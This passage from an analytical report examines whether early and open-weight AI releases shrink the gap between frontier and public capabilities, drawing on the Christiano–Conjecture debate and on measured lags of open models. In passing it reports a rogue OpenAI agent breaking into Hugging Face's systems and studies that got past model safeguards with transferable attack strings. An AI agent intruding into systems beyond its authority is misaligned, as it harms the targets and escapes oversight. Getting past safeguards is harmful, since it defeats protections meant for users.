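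Unlike the public releases of ChatGPT and R1, such incidents may not come to regulators' attention in time for them to respond. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's duty to report serious incidents has important limits. It cites the Hugging Face case and two other incidents from 2026, one at RubyGems, which distributes open-source code, and one at an Australian government health portal. Similar cases could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

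Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose paying experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals and small government agencies as well as technology companies, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public, so restrictions can't gain much more time than that.

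They also explain why governments have done so little of this. It requires legislation, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. A president can act alone to restrict an AI company within days. Shocks make this imbalance worse by creating pressure for quick, visible action. The government's order against Claude Fable 5 came three days after launch and lasted 18 days, whereas a hospital that needs more staff to install patches has to wait for the next budget.

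## Whether early release makes later jumps smaller or brings them sooner

Slow institutions need both small surprises and time to adapt. Early release may make the surprises smaller but leave less time. People who have used this year's model will find next year's less surprising, but a popular model attracts money and competitors, so the next one may arrive sooner. AI safety researchers argued about this trade-off in early 2023, while companies were rushing to respond to ChatGPT.

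### Christiano's half-year

Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that later made ChatGPT easy to talk to. Some people in AI safety thought this work was harmful because it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replied that avoiding the technique would have left people underestimating AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later".

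The later change would be abrupt because easy improvements would still be available, and people would make them all at once when they realised what AI could do. Spending could also rise abruptly, because a company that pays $1 billion to train a model can multiply its budget by ten more easily than one that already pays $10 billion.

Christiano put numbers on this a few weeks later, in a reply to critics. Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away, and that something makes today's AI look as good as it would otherwise have looked in a year. He guessed that this would bring the danger forward by only six months, because building chips, training researchers and developing products would still take time. The world loses a year with weak AI, but progress that would have taken nine years takes nine and a half. The extra half-year comes when AI is more powerful, and if a year of safety work is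 worth twice as much by then, it makes up for the lost year.

Both numbers can vary. Let *c* be the share of the lost time that comes back later, and *v* the value of a later year compared with an early one. For each year of acceleration, measured in early years,

net gain = c × v − 1

| Share recovered (*c*) | Later years worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
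| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A quarter | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Half | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Nine tenths | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Later in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano estimated that the share recovered for progress in AI agent software could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, a range that covers most of this table. He thought a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study failures in systems that closely resembled the dangerous ones. He expected the value of a day of policy work to double several times.

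The share recovered can't be half for every kind of AI progress, because the average is zero. If every kind were a day further along, dangerous AI would arrive exactly a day earlier and no time would be recovered. Christiano expected the share to be above zero for neglected areas, since they would attract a lot of money later anyway. He expected it to be well below zero for improvements in the supply and quality of chips, meaning that a day's progress there would bring the danger forward by more than a day. A popular release speeds up both kinds of progress, because it gets companies to try easy software improvements and persuades investors to pay for new chip factories. Nobody knows, therefore, the right value of *c* for a release like ChatGPT.

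Christiano thought faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and by 2023 he considered it probably harmful, though less harmful than it looked. But he would have welcomed much earlier progress. If humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, he argued, AI would already have been using a large share of the world's computers, so further progress would have been slower and easier to regulate.

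### Conjecture's objection

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected the idea that researchers should get as much as they can out of existing models to prevent surprises later. Conjecture argued that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Showing the public what a model can do also shows every developer what to build on. Nobody knew which abilities were safe in which model, so Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that is weighted more heavily against us each time.

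Its main example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step in writing. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew this trick for a few years before it spread. Companies then trained models to write out their reasoning. Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress drastically.

Christiano disagreed. He wrote that people had discovered the trick independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it caught on when models became good enough for it to help. He also questioned what training models to reason this way had added, since ChatGPT didn't depend on it. Conjecture was right that this training mattered, as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later made large gains by training models to reason at length. But if several people find a trick within two months, one group's silence won't delay it for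 long, even if the trick is important.

Conjecture also drew a graph in which a small early improvement moves an exponential curve upwards and brings catastrophe much closer. The algebra doesn't support this. Suppose that capability starts at C and doubles every *d* months, and that a discovery provides *a* months' worth of progress at once. Capability after *t* months is then

C × 2^((t+a)/d) instead of C × 2^(t/d)

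Every later level arrives *a* months sooner, however far away it is. The deadline moves no further than that, even though the vertical gap between the curves keeps growing and looks alarming. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. The graph also assumes that the curve keeps its shape after the early improvement, which Christiano denied.

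A researcher at OpenAI suggested in the discussion that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it speeds up so much that capability would reach infinity on a particular date. In the simplest version, capability is proportional to one divided by the time left, so doubling capability halves the time left. That saves five years if ten remain but only one year if two remain, so an early improvement would matter more than a late one of the same proportion. AI systems that do AI research might produce growth a little like this, at least for a while, but nobody in the exchange showed that they would.

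A researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. If progress followed an underlying trend, an unusually large advance should be followed by a slower period. The researchers found no sign of one. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's view that slower progress later offsets early progress, because their dataset was small and they hadn't done rigorous statistics.

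Conjecture and Christiano agreed that faster progress had become harmful, though Conjecture dated the change to GPT-2. They disagreed more about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thought people would have found most of the important techniques anyway. Conjecture thought large language models had become dominant partly by accident, after GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to them, and that many other kinds of AI would have been safer. If Conjecture was right, early releases changed the field's direction as well as speeding it up, and a later slowdown would not make up for the change in direction.

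### How many weeks did ChatGPT cost?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried to estimate the harm ChatGPT had done. He argued that it had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had made such an impression because people's perceptions were so far behind what the models could do, and that this gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

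Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the new money was going more directly into dangerous research than most AI investment, and that there was some chance of a much larger effect on the race.

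GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which gives a rough check on these guesses. If GPT-4 alone would have set off the same rush, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by 15 weeks at most, and brought powerful AI forward by less, because progress depends on more than money. The top of Habryka's range would then be too high. But people might have overlooked GPT-4, as they had GPT-3.5, until somebody built a good chatbot with it. In that case, ChatGPT could have brought powerful AI forward by more than either of them thought.

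Habryka was even more worried about the number of companies involved, because he expected regulation to be harder with both Google and Microsoft racing. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Public alarm might also make regulation easier, as it seems to have done in Europe.

### What OpenAI's forecasters expected

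OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a release leads to racing, lower safety standards and faster AI development. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited people who had done well in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes in the model's timing, publicity and sale would affect signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

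OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further wait. It cited acceleration risk as one reason it had already spent months on safety work. Some copies of the system card say six months and others say eight, but OpenAI also wrote that it had been preparing the deployment since early August, about seven months before the launch.

OpenAI had learned that quiet publicity doesn't always keep attention low, especially when a release makes new abilities easy to use. It launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, for example, but the product still drew wide attention. Another part of the assessment concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

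These forecasts support Conjecture's side, but OpenAI published no probabilities, so we can't tell whether the forecasters expected six more months to make a large or tiny difference. OpenAI also doesn't mention asking them whether the wait would have made GPT-4 a bigger shock when it came out. Christiano could accept all their predictions and still argue that some of the time saved would be lost later.

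### How rivals answered ChatGPT

Google reacted within weeks. According to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a post summarising the New York Times report, adds that Google set up a fast-track "Green Lane" for reviewing whether AI products were fair and ethical. Google also planned to let development teams do some of these reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

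Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. CSET similarly wrote later that year that ChatGPT appeared to have caused "frantic corner-cutting", and contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Helen Toner, who co-wrote this criticism, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

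These reports are good evidence that ChatGPT made rivals hurry their releases, but weaker evidence that better AI arrived sooner, because they describe plans and memos rather than results. Part of Google's response was to release chatbots it had already built but kept from the public, which shrinks the gap between internal and public models without requiring new research. The money that followed probably sped up research, but nobody has measured by how much.

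Keeping models secret doesn't reliably prevent racing either. Anthropic's restraint may have contributed to the ChatGPT launch, since rumours about its unreleased chatbot reportedly made OpenAI hurry. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks. The public was already used to chatbots by then, so a release can evidently alarm competitors without shocking the public.

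Later events partly support both sides. OpenAI's steady releases after ChatGPT made later steps feel smaller, enough that GPT-5 disappointed many people. But the slowdown Christiano predicted hasn't happened yet. Greenblatt estimates that the best public models improved faster in 2025 than in 2024. This doesn't prove Christiano wrong, because progress in 2025 might have been even faster if the rush of investment had started later. Companies can also still increase their spending, and the slowdown should come only when they no longer can.

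### How rivals answered DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek gave its competitors more than OpenAI had, because it published R1's weights and training method. Within four days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model, which learned to check its own work on a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. This fell far short of reproducing R1, but it showed how quickly others could use the training method.

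More Chinese companies soon published strong open models. Taboga lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax's M2. American companies published models too, including OpenAI's two open-weight models and the Gemma and Nemotron families from Google and Nvidia. Nvidia also released training data and methods for some of its models. Taboga compares this with how software companies responded to free software. Microsoft, for example, stopped fighting the free operating system Linux and began selling services that used it.

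R1's role in this is easy to overstate. Google had been publishing Gemma models since February 2024. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini 11 days after R1, but had announced it in December. Given Altman's comments at the time, R1 probably did affect OpenAI's decision to publish open weights. That decision changed what the company released, but it is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models improved.

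R1's recipe was most useful to developers who were behind. OpenAI already had a method that worked, but companies without one could now copy DeepSeek's. Publishing a method in this way may hardly advance the frontier but still bring forward the date when many people have the capability. That date can matter more to defenders than the date when the first developer has it, because it determines how long they have to prepare. Early release may bring both dates forward, but Christiano's arithmetic covers only the first developer's.

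Rivals can also learn from a hosted model by training on its answers. In February 2026, Taboga reports, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga describes the claims as contested, and also explains why copying answers may not be enough. Suppose that the copy has a probability *e* of departing from the original's approach at each step. Over *T* steps, the probability of at least one departure is

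1 − (1 − e)^T

If a model trained to copy a released model's outputs has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so at some point in 63% of 100-step tasks. It has seen few examples of how to recover, because the released model hadn't made the same mistakes. Developers can also hide their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. A rival can therefore use a released model to catch up on short tasks more easily than on long ones.

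### Sharing information instead of capability

Christiano later distinguished between telling the public what AI systems can do and making those systems more capable, which the argument with Conjecture had mixed together. He was ambivalent about improving AI agents, and advised against deliberately improving them as a way to increase safety. But he strongly favoured publishing information about them, including test results and descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses. In this report's terms, publishing that information raises P, what institutions believe the best AI can do, and leaves F almost unchanged.

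Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the information is mostly new to outsiders. The keenest developers were already short of chips and trained staff, so more excitement wouldn't help them much. Governments, by contrast, respond to clear evidence and agreement among experts. He had an interest in the answer, because he had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, and was encouraging it to publish more.

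In practice the two are hard to separate. To find out what a model can do, testers have to build good tools around it, and anyone who reads about those tools can use them to make better agents. If the testers use poor tools, the model looks safer than it is. Companies might also compete for the best score. ARC Evals reduced that risk in its first results by publishing how many agents had completed each task, which made the agents harder to compare.

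The more basic problem is that people may ignore the information, as most ignored GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview worked much better, because the company could point to specific flaws in widely used software and let the software's maintainers check for themselves. Anthropic's rivals also learned that such a model was possible, but they were already trying to build one.

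## Whether open models below the frontier shrink the overhang

The basic case for publishing the weights of models below the frontier is that people find it harder to ignore a model they have tried than a report about what AI can do. By itself, such a release can shrink the overhang only by raising P, and it raises P only among people who had thought AI was weaker than the released model. The further open models trail the frontier, the fewer such people there are.

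### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

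An open model falls a day further behind every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figures for earlier models also date from the day of release, when the lag is shortest: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. If open models trail by *g* months at release and a new one takes the lead every *T* months, then

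average lag = g + T ÷ 2

When the leading open model is two months behind the frontier at release and is replaced every three months, the average lag is three and a half months. People who rely on open models are therefore usually further behind than they were at release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day in a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it used an index combining many benchmarks to find the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

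The average gap in score was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. OpenAI is only one company, but this suggests that six months is a better estimate than four.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at three months and about 7 points. The increase from 7 points to 8 may not mean much, because Epoch's scores change as new results come in. In October, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the 2026 data those models are less than 3 points apart.

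In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the open-source software organisation Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line that put the gap at zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for that date. Dborin also found that the average gap over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

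Government testers have looked most closely at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, then had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

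*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier, and about as well overall as one from six months earlier.

The gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed further. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compared the two models on three new networks. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days, or about five months, after Mythos 5 launched.

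| Measurement | Skill | Open models trailed by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
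| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

A model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's general index. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of its hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

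### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that companies with open models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose data developers can't get.

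CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern:

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school maths competition) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

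Training for the test can't explain all of this. The science and maths tests have become too easy to separate the best models, since no model can score much above 98.6%. But Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lee and Barry's broader index still put it more than half a year behind.

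Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may also make open models look better than they are. In April 2026 a White House memorandum argued that models distilled from American ones "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

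Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. For hacking, the gap between what customers can do with hosted and open models may therefore be smaller than the test scores imply.

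### A worked example

Suppose the best internal model is four months ahead of the best hosted one, which is roughly what the evidence suggests for Anthropic during most of 2026. Suppose also that the best open model is three months behind the best hosted one. Somebody who knows only open models is then seven months behind the frontier. The months add up, but the ratios in capability multiply. If time horizons double every *d* months, the formula 2^(g/d) gives:

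| Doubling time *d* | Internal ÷ hosted (4 months) | Hosted ÷ open (3 months) | Internal ÷ open (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4.4 months | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

If Mozilla's figure of 5.5 months for closed models is right, an open model that can complete five-hour tasks would exist alongside an internal model that can complete 12-hour ones.

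Suppose a developer publishes a better open model, only one month behind the best hosted one. The person who follows open models is then five months behind instead of seven, and at the same doubling time the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.9. Even if open models caught up with hosted ones completely, that person would still be four months behind, with a ratio of 1.7. Someone who already uses the best hosted model would stay four months behind in both cases.

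People who run models on their own computers are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics chip match the frontier within a year. If they take the full year, a home user is 16 months behind the best internal model, which is a ratio of 7.5 at Mozilla's doubling time. The largest open models don't fit on such machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Taboga. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, but the two Mac Studios Meta suggests for its own open model hold at most 1,024.

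Someone who knows the size of the two gaps can correct for them by testing an open model and multiplying the result. A good public estimate of the gaps could therefore help more than a slightly better open model. But the correction assumes steady progress, so it fails when frontier capabilities jump.

### Did earlier open models give warning?

Frontier capabilities jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but open models showed no sign of the jump. GLM-5.2, which came out two months later, scored 21.4% on CAISI's test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate of the gap between open and frontier models couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Anyone following only open models would have seen nothing comparable until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

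The public could look at several open models before ChatGPT came out. In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, which was about as good as the original GPT-3 from 2020, though researchers had to apply for the full weights. In July BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download. In August Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT-175B, on a website that American adults could use for free.

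None of this prepared people for ChatGPT's release in November. News coverage of BlenderBot 3 focused on its silly and offensive answers, including rude remarks about Mark Zuckerberg. AI researchers' forecasts that summer were nearly the same as in 2016.

OPT and BLOOM were poor demonstrations of what frontier models could do. At two bytes per parameter, each needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, so few institutions could run them. They were about two years behind the frontier in raw ability. Neither had the training with human feedback that made ChatGPT easy to use, so someone who did get BLOOM running might have come away less impressed with AI than before.

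In principle, outsiders could have used the weights to add that kind of training and show everyone what a language model could do in conversation. Researchers at Stanford did something like this in March 2023, when they turned a small model from Meta's next family into a passable assistant called Alpaca for less than $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. By then, though, they had seen from ChatGPT that it was worth doing. Open weights let outsiders uncover latent capability early, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

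DeepSeek's V3 was a much better warning because it was close to the frontier. It scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while GPT-4o scored 95.5. In 2023, the well-known open model Llama 2 scored only 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But V3 raised P mainly among people who were already paying attention and least needed a warning.

### What people can learn from a weaker model

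Outside researchers can run experiments on an open model that a hosted service might block. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) used GLM-5.3 to study the delay between a security fix for the Firefox browser becoming public and users receiving it. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can conclude that they need to deliver fixes faster, whichever model attackers have. But the study appeared in late October, more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and gave a concrete example of a danger that was already known. The researchers would have needed Anthropic's permission to do the same work with Mythos Preview in April.

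Findings from weak models sometimes carry over to strong ones. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University used small open models to find strings of text that got past the models' safeguards. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which were far more capable, but they seldom worked on Claude 2. Without access to the closed models, nobody could tell which ones the strings would work on.

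Open models can also give people practical experience. According to Baptista and Chen, Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the rogue OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. The company learned what AI can do for a defender in a real emergency.

For most people, though, a hosted model is both stronger and easier to use, so an open release adds little experience they couldn't already get. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached millions through a free hosted app. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automated tasks. A company that uses one to sort invoices will learn how well AI does that task, but not much about what frontier models can do.

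Outsiders can learn more from a published method than from the model itself. If a small company gets a result with that method, larger companies with more chips can presumably do at least as well, so the result sets a minimum for F. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got its hacking skills from longer and more varied training. A reader could infer that laboratories with better base models would gain even more from the same training.

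But this is only a minimum, because closed labs have methods of their own. Interconnects suggests that they may pull ahead in at least one area by training directly on user feedback. A company gets less of this feedback when others host its model. Closed labs can also adopt a published recipe, which raises F. If they do so in private, the public may end up further behind, even though it learned something from the paper.

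Of these routes, only competition can shrink F − H and so help people who already use the best hosted model. There is some evidence that competition speeds up releases. On the day of the DeepSeek crash, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Taboga found that the American companies responded to Kimi K3 with rapid product releases. If such pressure brought the best hosted model forward by a month, everyone who follows hosted models would be a month closer to the frontier.

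More recent events suggest that competitive pressure to release has limits. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models even though Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind. Axios had already observed in August that some American laboratories were slowing their releases for security reasons while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Competition probably speeds up releases that companies are delaying for commercial reasons more than releases they consider dangerous. It can also give companies another reason to keep their best models private if they fear being copied.

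### False confidence and new shocks

People who mistake a weaker model for the best available will underestimate what AI can do. If a hospital had tested its network in July by letting Kimi K3 attack it, and every attack had failed, it would still have had little reason to feel secure, because the best American models scored more than twice as high at hacking.

A narrow gap between open and hosted models can also be misleading, because the distance between H and O does not measure the distance between F and H. An open model could equal every model on sale while a company kept one a year ahead in its data centre. If free models nearly match expensive ones, people may conclude that the leading companies have run out of ideas. David Sacks reasoned in a similar way after GPT-5.

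No study seems to have measured how often open models create false confidence, so these dangers are plausible but unproven. R1 mostly had the opposite effect, persuading many people that Chinese companies were closer to the frontier than they had thought.

The other difficulty is that this sudden correction was the shock. Open models close to the frontier are the most informative, but their release is also the most likely to cause alarm. Releasing open models in small steps would help only if people noticed the steps.

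An open release can harm network defenders even when it doesn't surprise them, because it can end their adaptation buffer. Z.ai recognised this risk with GLM-5.3, so it gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular later found that the model could complete three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

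In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had also found that the safeguards of earlier open models did little to stop it. Two weeks is far too short to repair much software.

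Defenders who have correct beliefs about AI may still be unprepared. They had known about Mythos since April, but when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, thousands of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch.

A writer for Lawfare concluded that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and rely less on guardrails and export bans. Putting such a model on every desk is unrealistic for now because of the hardware it needs, but the advice is still sensible, and open models have made it more convincing.

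### Who gets closer to the frontier?

Whether an open release shrinks the overhang depends on what an institution believed beforehand and what it concludes from the new model. Keep the internal model's four-month lead, and suppose that somebody publishes an open model two months behind the best hosted one, and so six months behind the frontier:

| Institution | Months behind before | Months behind after |
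|---|---|---|
| A school that last looked at AI a year ago and tries the new model | 12 | 6 |
| A council that last looked at AI a year ago and ignores it | 12 | 12 |
| A bank that uses the best hosted model | 4 | 4 |
| A ministry that has read a developer's detailed account of its internal model | 1 | 1 |
| A newspaper that used to follow hosted models and now assumes the open one is just as good | 4 | 6 |

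The overhang shrinks for the school, stays the same for the council, the bank and the ministry, and grows for the newspaper. A country with many schools like this one would benefit from open releases, especially if the schools couldn't use hosted models because of privacy rules or cost.

These numbers apply if the companies don't react. If the open release pushes the leading company to sell its internal model two months sooner, the bank will be only two months behind. If the company uses the published method and keeps the results to itself, the bank might be five or six months behind without having done anything differently. In the table, only the ministry is less than four months behind, and that isn't because of an open model.
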